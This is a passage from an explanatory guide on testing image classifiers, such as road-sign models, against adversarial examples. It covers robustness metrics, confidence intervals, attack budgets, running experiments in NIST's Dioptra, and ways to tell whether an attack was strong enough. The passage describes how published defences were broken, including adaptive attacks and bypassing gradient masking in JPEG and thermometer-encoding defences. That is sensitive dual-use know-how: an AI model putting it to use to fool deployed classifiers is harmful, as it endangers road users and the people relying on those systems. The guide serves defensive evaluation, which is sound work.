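Some people reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which gives a single number for all budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that this area depends on where the curve starts, so it doesn't fairly compare models with different ordinary accuracy. It is better to publish the curve and mark the budget that matters for the decision.

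### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Suppose that a tester has N pictures. The model classifies C of them correctly without an attack, and R of those are still correct after every attack the tester tried within the budget. Then:

- Clean accuracy = C / N
- Robust accuracy = R / N
- Attack success rate = (C − R) / C

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model gets right under every permitted change, so R / N is only an upper limit on it.

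Researchers disagree about how to calculate the attack success rate. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of pictures the model got right before the attack, as above. Cinà and colleagues divide by the total number of pictures and count every one the model gets wrong after the attack, which gives 1 − R/N. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy. A model with exactly those scores has an attack success rate of 36% by the first formula and 53% by the second. If testers publish N, C and R, readers can calculate either rate.

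A buyer can use clean accuracy to see how much accuracy a defence loses on ordinary inputs, but only by comparing it with an undefended model's. Clean accuracy does not measure resistance to attacks. According to Bunzel, papers on robust models almost never give this comparison. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than normally trained models of the same or a closely related design. For the department, that could mean many more misread signs even when nobody is attacking.

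Robust accuracy counts all errors equally, so reading "stop" as "give way" counts the same as reading it as "speed limit 80". If only some errors are dangerous, the tester should also run a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, and count only the pictures that receive that label. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how rare adversarial examples are. If every picture has exactly one permitted change that fools the model, robust accuracy is 0%, the same as for an undefended model. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticizes the metric for this and proposes measuring how hard it is to find a change that works. The criticism is fair when the attacker has little time or knowledge, but it matters less when they have a copy of the model and plenty of time to search.

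The attack success rate can make a useless model look good. A classifier that answers "stop" to everything has a rate of 0% by the first formula, because no change to the picture alters its answer. Reports should therefore always give clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate.

### Combining attacks picture by picture

A careful tester runs more than one attack and counts a picture as misread if any of them succeeds, because an attacker who has several attacks will use whichever one works. Suppose the classifier reads all 100 test pictures correctly without an attack. Attack A makes it misread 30 of them and attack B makes it misread 25, with 10 pictures misread under both. Together the attacks cause 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 misread pictures, so robust accuracy is 55%. A tester who reported only the stronger attack would overstate it as 70%.

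*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses the term "attack bundling" for the correct method, which counts a picture as correctly classified only if the model withstands every attack on it. Reporting accuracy separately for each attack can greatly overstate robustness. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different picture in a set of 100, the model scores 99% against every attack, but its robust accuracy is zero.

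In practice the gap is usually smaller. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. For the models in their main results, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most about two percentage points compared with the best single attack. The more important benefit is that the tester doesn't have to guess which attack will work. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, the four attacks individually left accuracy at 79%, 40%, 32% and 20%, and together they left it at 18.5%. The model's clean accuracy was also 79%, so a tester who had used only the weakest attack would have reported a perfect defence.

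To combine the results of several attacks, the tester needs a record of which pictures each attack caused the model to misclassify. The totals in the 100-picture example show only that robust accuracy was between 45% and 70%. The department's contract should therefore ask for the results for each picture.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow notes that some attackers can't, because they have too little time or because the service bans accounts that seem to be experimenting. But someone who has extracted the road-sign software from a vehicle can experiment at home and put up only the sticker that worked.

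### How many pictures to test

HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* is a tutorial for a US defence library that tests the robustness of image models. It runs 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on ten overhead pictures of buildings, ships and vehicles, and reports a clean accuracy of 0.8, a robust accuracy of 0.0 and a "mean delta" of 33.07. The mean delta is much larger than the budget because it is an average L2 distance. Each picture has 150,528 numbers, and changing all of them by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of about 39.

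With ten pictures, the accuracy figures are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula, for a measured share p of n pictures, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the clean accuracy, this gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible. For the robust accuracy it gives 0% to 0%, as though ten pictures had settled the matter. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval to avoid this collapse. With z = 1.96, it is

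[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the centre of the range towards 50%, most strongly when n is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this shift is what keeps the interval from shrinking to nothing or going past 0% or 100%. The results for HEART's ten pictures, the 100-picture example and a larger test are:

| Result | Measured accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
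|---|---|---|
| 8 correct of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 0 correct of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 55 correct of 100 | 55% | 45% to 64% |
| 800 correct of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |
| 0 correct of 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.4% |

HEART's tutorial demonstrates the attack on only ten pictures to save computing time. That is enough to show clearly that the attack works, since the number of correct predictions fell from eight to none. But ten pictures are too few to choose between two models based on the 80% accuracy measured before the attack.

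The Wilson interval can also fall short of its intended 95% coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that it captured the true value as little as 89% of the time in an extreme case, with 11 observations and a true share of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval almost always reaches 95% coverage but is slightly wider. For 0 correct out of 10, its upper limit is 31%. NIST's statistics handbook describes both the Wilson method and an exact calculation of this kind, so a tester can cite the agency for either.

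Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many pictures. Around 1,000 pictures give a margin of roughly 3 percentage points either way, and a margin of 1 point takes nearly 10,000. PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts needs about 1,000 gradient calculations per picture, so the larger test can take a lot of computing time. For the department, 1,000 pictures is probably a sensible compromise, with extra pictures of stop signs if those matter most, because a set of 1,000 may contain only 20 of them.

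These formulas assume that the pictures are independent and represent what the model will see. HEART's tutorial uses the first ten pictures in a test set, which could easily be unrepresentative if the file is ordered in any way. A thousand frames from a video of 50 road signs are much less informative than pictures of 1,000 different signs, because attacks on frames of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. With such a video, the tester should count signs instead of frames, or use a method that allows for the grouping.

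The intervals also don't account for a weak attack. If the tester ran FGSM on a million pictures, the interval would be very narrow, but it would describe only accuracy under FGSM.

### Random seeds and repeated runs

Two runs of the same test can give different numbers because the software may choose the pictures, their order and the attack's starting points at random. A seed is a number that fixes these choices. Inkawhich sets it to 42, so someone else with the same software and hardware should get the same result or something very close. But a single seed doesn't show whether another would give a noticeably different result. The tester should repeat the test with several seeds, chosen beforehand so that nobody can pick the one with the most flattering result.

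The way to combine repeated runs depends on where the randomness is. If it is in the attack, the tester should combine the runs picture by picture, as with different attacks. An attacker with ten random starts needs only one to succeed, so averaging the runs would make the model look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier research.

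Some defences make the model itself random, for example by adding noise to each picture before classifying it. The same altered picture may then fool the model on one attempt and not on the next. Croce and Hein ran their attacks five times on such models and reported the average and the spread. The average is the right measure if the attacker gets only one attempt. If the attacker can keep submitting the same picture until it fools the model, the tester should measure how often the attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

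### Budgets for stickers, malware and network traffic

Small L∞ and L2 budgets come from research on changes that people can't see, but attackers often don't need their changes to be invisible. Carlini and colleagues call these budgets highly limited as a description of real threats. They still consider them useful because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Passing a test with small budgets is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle those attacks.

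For example, a black sticker on a white part of a road sign changes some pixels by nearly the full range, so it breaks any reasonable L∞ budget even if it covers only a small part of the sign. The L2 distance doesn't help much either. HEART's tutorial also tests a patch of up to 45 by 45 pixels, about 4% of the image. If a square patch of that size changed each of its color values by half the full range, the L2 distance would be 39. That is close to the 33 for the PGD attack, even though a vandal could put a patch on a sign but couldn't spread faint noise over the whole image, as the PGD attack did.

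For stickers, the department should define the budget by what someone can do to a sign. For example, it might allow two black or white stickers that cover at most 10% of the sign, and test at distances of 5 to 30 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees, in daylight and at dusk. It should also require that a person can still read the sign. A vehicle's camera captures each sign in many frames as it approaches, so the metric needs to define success across those frames. One option is to count an attack as successful if the model gets the sign wrong in more than half of them.

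Changes to malware don't have to be small, since the attacker can double the size of the file as long as the program still does its harm. A sensible attack budget is a list of edits that don't break the program, like those in IBM's toolkit, and a limit on how many can be made.

Network traffic has similar constraints. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested 15 models that label records of network traffic as normal or malicious. Alatawi used eight attacks to alter malicious records to fool one neural network, then tried the altered records on the other models too. On average, the models caught 87% of malicious records when none were altered, but only 67% when the test set also included the altered records.

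The 67% understates the problem because it mixes 230,879 unaltered malicious records with 205,224 altered ones. If the models still caught 87% of the unaltered records, they must have caught only about 45% of the altered ones and missed about 55%. This fits the average attack success rate of 0.56 in the body of the paper, though not the 0.41 in its abstract. Alatawi divides by all altered records, including those the models would have missed anyway. Since the models missed 13% before any alteration, the share missed because of the attacks is probably somewhat less than 55%.

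Alatawi says that the attacks used a consistent configuration but gives no epsilon in the description of the set-up, so a reader would have to look for it in the published code. Even with an epsilon, a reader would find it hard to judge whether an attacker could produce these records, because the attacks changed numerical summaries of the traffic, not the traffic itself. Alatawi therefore presents the results as a test of the models' sensitivity. Such an attack might reduce the number of bytes in a record without reducing the number of packets, or make a connection shorter than the intrusion needs. Vassilev and colleagues describe FENCE, a method that preserves these dependencies between features when it searches for an attack.

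A more realistic budget would list the fields the attacker controls and the direction each can change. For example, an attacker can usually add padding or wait longer between packets, but can't send less data than the intrusion requires. The tester could allow up to 20% more bytes and two seconds of extra delay, recalculate every field that depends on those, and replay the altered traffic on an isolated network to confirm that the intrusion still works.

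## Building and running the experiment in Dioptra

The department now has an attack, a budget and 1,000 pictures. A single Python script would be the quickest way to run one attack at one budget. Dioptra is worth setting up when there are dozens of runs to keep track of, or when someone else will have to repeat them.

### The parts of the platform

Dioptra is a set of small programs that communicate over a network. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, a tester can run them all on a laptop or spread them over several machines, with the heavy calculations on a machine that has graphics processors (GPUs). The central program is an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests in a fixed format. A tester can send requests through a web interface or from Python, using a client library that NIST supplies. Other software can also use the API because it follows REST, a common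 convention for web requests.

When the tester submits a run, the API puts it in a queue, and a free worker picks it up. Each worker is a Docker container, a package that holds a version of Python and the libraries the code needs. The worker runs the code and records its statistics, metrics and output files. A separate data store holds these results, along with datasets and models. NIST's installation also includes MLflow, a widely used program for tracking machine learning experiments.

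The department could run the web interface on an office computer and a worker on a rented machine with a GPU. Staff could then submit fifty runs on Friday and read the results on Monday.

### Where the attack comes from

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as primarily a platform for running custom code in an organized and reproducible way. The tester has to supply the attack, normally from a library. The best known is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python collection of attacks and defences. HEART, the US defence library whose ten-picture test appeared earlier, builds on ART. In the white-box tutorial, HEART loads ART's attack methods and adds its own functions around them.

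HEART also has defences. Its *How to Create Defenses* covers adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), which HEART calls the gold standard, as well as JPEG compression, a detector for adversarial examples and a few others. In its *DoD Tutorial*, a fictional user called Amelia uses PGD to attack a model that detects objects in drone pictures, then tries to protect the model with JPEG compression. Compression is meant to remove many of the attacker's tiny changes along with other fine detail.

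A library like ART takes in a model and some pictures and returns altered pictures. Dioptra queues the runs and keeps a history of them, which ART doesn't do. A Dioptra function can call ART in a few lines. Two laboratories that use the same version of ART with the same settings are running the same attack, so a report should name the attack library and its version as well as the platform.

### Five steps from a function to a run

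NIST breaks the work into five steps. For the evasion test, they would be:

1. Write the functions in Python. The department needs one each to set the random seed, load the pictures, run the attack, collect the model's labels and count the results.
2. Register the functions in a plugin, which is a folder of Python files. For each function, the tester lists the inputs and outputs and gives each a type, such as "integer".
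3. Chain the functions into an entrypoint, a reusable workflow with some settings left open. Here the open settings are the budget, the number of attack steps, the seed and the location of the pictures.
4. Create an experiment, the container that groups related runs, and attach the entrypoint to it. Users can run only the entrypoints attached to that experiment.
5. Run a job, which is one run of the entrypoint with all the settings filled in.

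The first step requires little that is specific to Dioptra. The example function in NIST's *Plugins* is ordinary Python with one extra line above it, `@pyplugs.register`. The names of the registered inputs must match those in the code exactly. Parts of this page are unfinished, and it has only a placeholder where it should explain the order of arguments. Testers don't need to know the order if they pass every argument by name, which NIST recommends anyway.

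The tester writes the entrypoint's workflow, called a task graph, in YAML, a plain text format that uses indentation to show what belongs to what. The sketch below takes its syntax and most of its steps from the examples in NIST's *Task Graph* and in the reference page NIST's *Entrypoints*, with an attack added:

```yaml
rng:
  configure_rng:
    seed: $seed
signs:
  load_from_disk:
    location: $location
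attacked:
  pgd_attack:
    model: $classifier
    pictures: $signs.pictures
    labels: $signs.labels
    epsilon: $epsilon
    steps: $steps
  dependencies: [rng]
clean_predictions:
  predict:
    model: $classifier
    pictures: $signs.pictures
attacked_predictions:
  predict:
    model: $classifier
    pictures: $attacked
metrics:
  run_metrics:
    labels: $signs.labels
    clean: $clean_predictions
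    attacked: $attacked_predictions
```

Each name at the left margin is a step, and the indented name below it is the Python function the step runs. A dollar sign marks a reference. `$attacked` refers to the output of the `attacked` step, and `$epsilon` is a setting the user supplies for each job. Dioptra uses these references to work out the order of the steps. For example, the attack uses the pictures from `signs`, so `signs` has to run first.

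The `dependencies` line makes Dioptra set the seed before it starts the attack. Dioptra can't work out this order itself, because setting the seed produces no output for the attack to use and nothing else in the file links the two steps. Without the line, the attack might start first, and two jobs with the same seed could give different results.

One of NIST's examples mistakenly refers to `$train`, but the step is called `trained_model`. Under NIST's rules, a name that matches no step is a setting that someone has to supply, so anyone who copies the example should change the reference to `$trained_model`.

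### What the type check catches

Before a run, Dioptra checks that each output has the type the next function requires. If a step passes text to a function that takes a table, Dioptra reports the mismatch, as NIST's *Entrypoints* explains. This can save hours when the mistake is in the last step of a six-hour job.

The check uses only the declared types, not the values. NIST's *Declarative Experiment Description* states that matching types are not enough to make an experiment correct. If the tester enters 8 for epsilon instead of 8/255, the job still runs because both are numbers. On images scaled from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 8 lets the attacker replace the whole image, and the model will probably score close to zero.

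A tester can make the check stricter by defining new types. In Dioptra, a simple type is only a name, and two types with different names don't match unless the tester declares one to be a kind of the other. The department could define one type for pictures scaled from 0 to 1 and another for normalized pictures. The check would then fail if someone connected normalized pictures to an attack written for the first type, the mistake that turned a budget of 0.3 into 0.09 in the digit example. This works only if each function's inputs and outputs are labelled correctly.

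A more dangerous mistake is to write a function that changes its inputs. NIST assumes that no function does this, but says that Dioptra can't enforce it. If the attack function alters the original pictures instead of a copy, and `clean_predictions` runs after the attack, it will receive the altered pictures. The job will finish normally but report the accuracy under attack as the clean accuracy. Dioptra won't flag the error, because the altered pictures have the right type.

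This is easy to notice in the sketch because every job measures clean accuracy again. With the same pictures and model, clean accuracy should be identical in every job, whatever the attack or budget. A tester who sees it change with epsilon should look for a fault in the code.

### Saving metrics, labels and altered pictures

Dioptra saves results in two forms. One is a metric, a single number attached to a job, which users can see in the web interface. The `run_metrics` function should save the three counts defined earlier: N (all pictures), C (correct before the attack) and R (still correct after it).

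An artifact is an output saved as a file. The department needs one for the label that the model gave each picture, since it can't combine several attacks picture by picture from totals alone. A second, shorter graph in the entrypoint lists what to save:

```yaml
saved_predictions:
  contents: $attacked_predictions
  task:
    name: DataframeArtifactTask
    kwargs:
      format: csv
```

For each kind of file, the tester writes a small piece of code to save and load it. The example in NIST's tutorial *Saving Artifacts* saves an array of numbers as a NumPy file, with an option that blocks Python's pickle format. This is a sensible choice for altered pictures because pickle files are dangerous.

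Later jobs can load an artifact as input. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that Dioptra reads the file back with the same version of the code that saved it, so a later change to the file format shouldn't make old results unreadable. The department could run one short job that loads the vendor's classifier file and saves it as an artifact, which every attack job would then take as `$classifier`.

Dioptra saves artifacts only after every step in the task graph has succeeded. If a job runs the attack for six hours and then crashes while counting the results, the altered pictures are lost. Jobs also have a time limit, which the tester may need to raise for a long attack. It is safer to use two entrypoints, one that makes and saves the altered pictures and another that loads them and measures accuracy. The department can then also change its metric later without repeating the attack.

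### Testing the set-up on a known result

A new installation can contain mistakes unrelated to the model, so it helps to start with an experiment that has published results. NIST's introductory tutorials teach the mechanics well enough, but they don't provide such an experiment for attacks or report any accuracy figures to match. The first tutorial prints a greeting, and later ones add random noise to an array of numbers, transform it and save it.

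The PyTorch tutorial by Inkawhich is a good substitute. Its code is public, the model is small enough for an ordinary computer, and the tutorial gives the model's accuracy under FGSM at seven budgets. The department could turn the tutorial's functions into a plugin and run one job for each budget. If the results closely match the published ones, the loading, attack and metrics steps are probably working. If accuracy at the largest budget is far above the published figure, the tester has probably applied the budget to normalized images.

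### Snapshots and what they leave out

Whenever someone edits an entrypoint, Dioptra keeps the old version as a snapshot. NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines a snapshot as a specific version of a resource at one point in time, and gives experiments, plugins, entrypoints and artifacts as examples. If the department tests the classifier in March, improves the attack in May and has to defend the March result in June, it can rerun the March workflow unchanged. NIST's *Experiments Client Methods* states that a new job uses the latest version of an entrypoint unless the user gives the number of an older snapshot, so the department would need to give the March snapshot's number.

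Snapshots preserve the instructions for an experiment, but other things can still change the result.

Hardware can make results differ between runs of the same job. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time. PGD can magnify the difference because it uses only the sign of the gradient. If a gradient value is very close to zero, a rounding error can turn it from positive to negative, and the attack then moves that pixel value a full step the other way. Over 100 steps, a few pictures near the boundary may end up with different labels. The department can measure this by running the same job three times with the same seed. If the results differ by 2 pictures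 in 1,000, a difference of 3 in another laboratory's result is no cause for concern.

Data outside Dioptra can also change. In the sketch, Dioptra records `$location`, the address of a folder, but if someone adds pictures or corrects labels there, a rerun will use the new contents. Saving the pictures and labels as an artifact avoids this. For a very large dataset, the tester can instead record a checksum, a short code calculated from the files that changes if any of them does.

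A test is hardest to repeat when the model runs on someone else's computer. If the department could reach the classifier only through the vendor's website, the vendor could replace the model and the snapshot would look the same. The tester can record the date and any version number the vendor provides, and save every answer as an artifact. These records show what the model did, but nobody can rerun the test on the old model once the vendor has replaced it.

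The report should also include the version of the worker's Docker container, which contains PyTorch and the attack library. A new version of either might change the attack's default settings, and NIST's examples of resources with snapshots don't include the container.

### From four attacks to 360 jobs

In NIST's *Motivation*, the agency gives the main reason for building Dioptra as a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets. Even a modest study can become large. Suppose a research team wants to compare 4 attacks at 5 budgets against 3 defences (none, JPEG compression and adversarial training) on 2 architectures, with 3 random seeds for the attack. Trying every combination takes

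4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 jobs

The running time depends heavily on the hardware. PGD with 100 steps and ten random starts on 1,000 images takes about a million gradient calculations. If a GPU can do 1,000 a second, one such job takes about 17 minutes, and 360 take 100 hours. If a CPU does 10 a second, the 360 jobs take more than a year.

Dioptra can hold all 360 jobs in one experiment, and a short Python loop can submit them. There are only six models (three defences on two architectures), so the team can train each one once, save it as an artifact and use it in 60 attack jobs. If the entrypoint both trained and attacked the model, the team would have to train 360 times.

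The function that fetches an experiment's metrics returns ten jobs at a time by default, so a script that reads only the first page will miss the other 350.

The easiest way to reduce the number of jobs is to drop unnecessary comparisons. The department is buying one model from one vendor, so it has no defences or architectures to compare, and its grid is 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 jobs. The research team could run everything with one seed, which takes 120 jobs, and add the other two seeds only at the most important budget, which takes 48 more, for a total of 168. FGSM without a random start needs only one seed because it involves no randomness.

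The team can also run fewer attacks by reusing successful pictures from smaller L∞ budgets. If a picture altered by at most 2/255 fools the model, it is also a valid adversarial example at 4/255, so the team can load it and attack only the rest. The jobs then have to run in order, from the smallest budget to the largest. The team would also lose a warning sign, because a faulty attack can make accuracy rise as the budget grows, and reusing successful pictures prevents that rise.

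### Covering every pair in 20 runs

Software testers have a more drastic method. Instead of trying every combination of settings, they choose a small set of runs in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. This is called pairwise testing. With 4 attacks and 5 budgets there are 20 attack–budget pairs, and each run can cover only one of them, so the design needs at least 20 runs. For this study, 20 are also enough:

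| Budget | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | None, A, 1 | JPEG, B, 3 | Training, A, 2 | None, B, 1 |
| 2/255 | JPEG, B, 2 | Training, A, 1 | None, B, 3 | JPEG, A, 2 |
| 4/255 | Training, A, 3 | None, B, 2 | JPEG, A, 1 | Training, B, 3 |
| 8/255 | None, B, 1 | JPEG, A, 3 | Training, B, 2 | None, A, 1 |
| 16/255 | JPEG, A, 2 | Training, B, 1 | None, A, 3 | JPEG, B, 2 |

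Each cell describes one run by its defence, architecture (A or B) and seed. Any two settings from different categories, such as JPEG compression and seed 1, are used together in at least one run.

The evidence for this method comes from ordinary software. NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most bugs and failures, and that progressively fewer involved three or more (NIST, 2009). In several studies, combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise testing, found as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

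This doesn't necessarily carry over to attacks on models. A software fault typically either appears or doesn't, and one run with the right pair of settings is enough to expose it. Robust accuracy is a quantity that may depend on the attack, the budget, the defence and the architecture all at once. In the table, the undefended model with architecture A appears in three runs, each with a different attack and budget, so those runs can't be used to plot a curve of accuracy against epsilon. If one run gave a surprisingly low score, it would also be hard to tell whether the attack, the budget or the lack of a defence was responsible.

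Pairwise testing is still useful for checking the experiment's own code, which is ordinary software. An attack may crash when combined with the JPEG step, or an architecture may expect pictures of a different size. The 20 runs would expose any fault that depends on two settings, and the team could do them with ten pictures each before starting the real test. It should then use its computing time to produce complete curves for the comparisons it cares about.

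### Languages, workers and access

Dioptra runs only Python code, but most attack libraries are in Python, and a Python function can communicate with other programs. If the road-sign software ran only on the vehicle's own computer, a function could send it pictures over a cable and read back the labels. The tester would have to write that function, and a white-box attack would still need access to the model's gradients.

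A standard installation sets up two workers, one with TensorFlow and one with PyTorch, the two best-known libraries for building neural networks. Both workers run on CPUs. NIST also provides GPU versions, but the user has to configure them, and a model that needs other libraries may require a custom container. The department could easily spend longer setting up a GPU worker than writing the attack.

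Access is a bigger concern. Version 1.1.0, the current release as of early December 2026, has user accounts with passwords, but NIST still lists access controls as "coming soon", and the only group for now is "public". A department that tests products from two competing vendors should therefore use two separate installations. A later release may change this, so the release notes are worth checking first.

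The lack of access controls also affects how far a buyer can trust a vendor's records. NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs* includes a function that deletes a job from an experiment and another that posts a number to a job as a metric. Both have legitimate uses, but a vendor that runs its own installation could delete the jobs with bad results and hand over the rest. A history that looks complete is good evidence only if the buyer trusts whoever controlled the server. The department would be better off running the tests itself, or at least repeating a few of the vendor's jobs.

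### Permission to attack a vendor's system

A buyer may also need permission to test an AI service. Pillsbury's *AI Testing*, a law firm's note on Dioptra, advises buyers to check beforehand that the licence doesn't restrict testing software, that the test won't disrupt the service or break the vendor's acceptable use policy, and whether they can run the testing tool locally to avoid sharing the model with a third party.

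The second point matters most for black-box tests of an online service. At up to 1,000 queries per picture, a test on 1,000 pictures could send the vendor a million requests, many of them slightly altered copies of the same image. This would look much like a real attack to the vendor, which might well suspend the account before the test finishes.

The department's position is easier because its contract provides a full copy of the model for testing, but "testing" could mean only measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs. The contract should say that the department may attack the model, calculate its gradients, copy it to a rented GPU machine and keep the altered pictures. It should also say who may see the results, since a licence that forbids publishing them would prevent the department from warning other cities about a sticker that fools the model.

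## Checking that the attack was strong enough to trust the result

Suppose the road-sign classifier has 85% accuracy under the department's white-box test. That is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because the tester may have picked a poor attack or made a mistake in the code. The true figure could be 84% or even zero. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but the defence's developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

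### How researchers broke published defences

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and got past all of them. One method, which used a second neural network to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, caught 98% of the adversarial examples when the attack ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "adversarial", and attacked that function. Any altered picture that it classified as the wrong digit had fooled both networks. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 distance between the original and altered pictures rose only from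 2.05 to 2.31.

This was an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used adaptive attacks on nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, whose developers had all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven of the defences only made the gradient hard to use, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

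By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences tried adaptive attacks on them, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defences they chose, without needing new techniques. The developers had often reused an attack that broke another defence instead of working out what would break theirs.

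One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Its inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. A tiny change to a picture can alter which values are largest, so the loss stays almost flat and then suddenly jumps. The gradient at one point describes only the flat part. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of the picture to find the overall slope, and 100 steps in that direction were enough for the attack to succeed.

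Adversarial training has held up much better. One early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was reported to be 47% accurate under attack, and later, stronger attacks lowered that only to 44%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All made adversarial training worse.

### Gradient masking

An attack such as PGD searches for adversarial examples by using the model's gradients to change the input in small steps that increase the model's error. Gradient masking makes those gradients useless to the attacker, so the attack can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. It can come from a calculation that isn't smooth, from randomness, or from a very long chain of calculations.

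Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.61 both become 1111110000. Most small changes to a pixel have no effect, so an attack has no gradient to follow. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to calculate the model's output but a smooth ramp to calculate the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

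The same method works on JPEG compression, which HEART offers as a defence. A compressed picture looks much like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if compression changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues attacked five defences that transform pictures before classification, including JPEG compression, and reduced the strongest to 0% accuracy. A tester who runs ordinary PGD against a JPEG defence in Dioptra will probably overestimate how well the defence works.

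Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that models for reading marks on ballots were so confident that the computer's rounding reduced their gradients to zero. Croce and Hein describe the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81%. An attack using the usual loss function only lowered accuracy to 80%, which made the defence look almost perfect, but the same attack with a different loss function lowered it to 41%. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant also restores the gradient without changing any label, because the highest score stays highest.

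### Checks on a test report

The department can look for signs of a weak attack without running anything itself. It can start with the curve of accuracy against epsilon, because the attack should succeed on nearly every picture once the budget is very large. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to defences that compress pictures, using PGD with 400 steps and a large budget. The attack succeeded against all the models except one. When the researchers replaced that model's gradient with random noise, the attack did about as well as before, so the real gradient had given it almost no useful information.

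The report should also show that doubling the number of attack steps leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. The original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All used only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted the attack from another point. PGD should also lower accuracy more than FGSM does, since it can take the same step and then improve on it.

A white-box attack should do better than a black-box one because the attacker has more information. For thermometer encoding, the developers' white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but a black-box attack using pictures made to fool a different model left only 67%. That gap should have made readers suspect that the white-box attack was too weak. A small gap is less worrying. On eight of the nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's main results, a black-box attack beat the best white-box attack by about 1 to 6 percentage points. The white-box attacks could have been better,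 but most of those models still kept more than 85% accuracy, so the defences had some value.

The most important check is whether somebody adapted the attack to the defence. The vendor should be able to name each step between the camera and the label, and explain how the attack dealt with it. If the product has a detector, the attack must try to fool the detector as well. Running PGD with the default settings is not an adaptive test. The department can also ask what the tester tried that didn't work. It should ask for the source code in the contract, because rebuilding a defence from a description is slow. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as evaluating them.

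A report can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticize researchers for treating the usual warning signs as a conclusive test. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item on the checklist they wrote.

Tramèr and colleagues describe an example of this, a defence that adds random noise to each picture and rejects the picture if the model's scores change in an unusual way. The developers reported a 71.4% detection rate, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear signs of a problem in the evaluation. But standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the model either misclassifies with unusually high confidence or only barely misclassifies, and the defence could detect both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture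 until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even after noise was added. The altered pictures always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of them.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Few buyers can afford to hire a researcher to design an attack for every product. The usual substitute is AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein that combines four attacks. The user has no settings to choose, which removes one common source of error. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for the field's main benchmark.

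Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget and halve them whenever progress stalls. One uses the usual loss function, and the other aims at nine wrong labels in turn with a loss function that resists masking. In its simplest form, for a picture that the model still labels correctly, this loss is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

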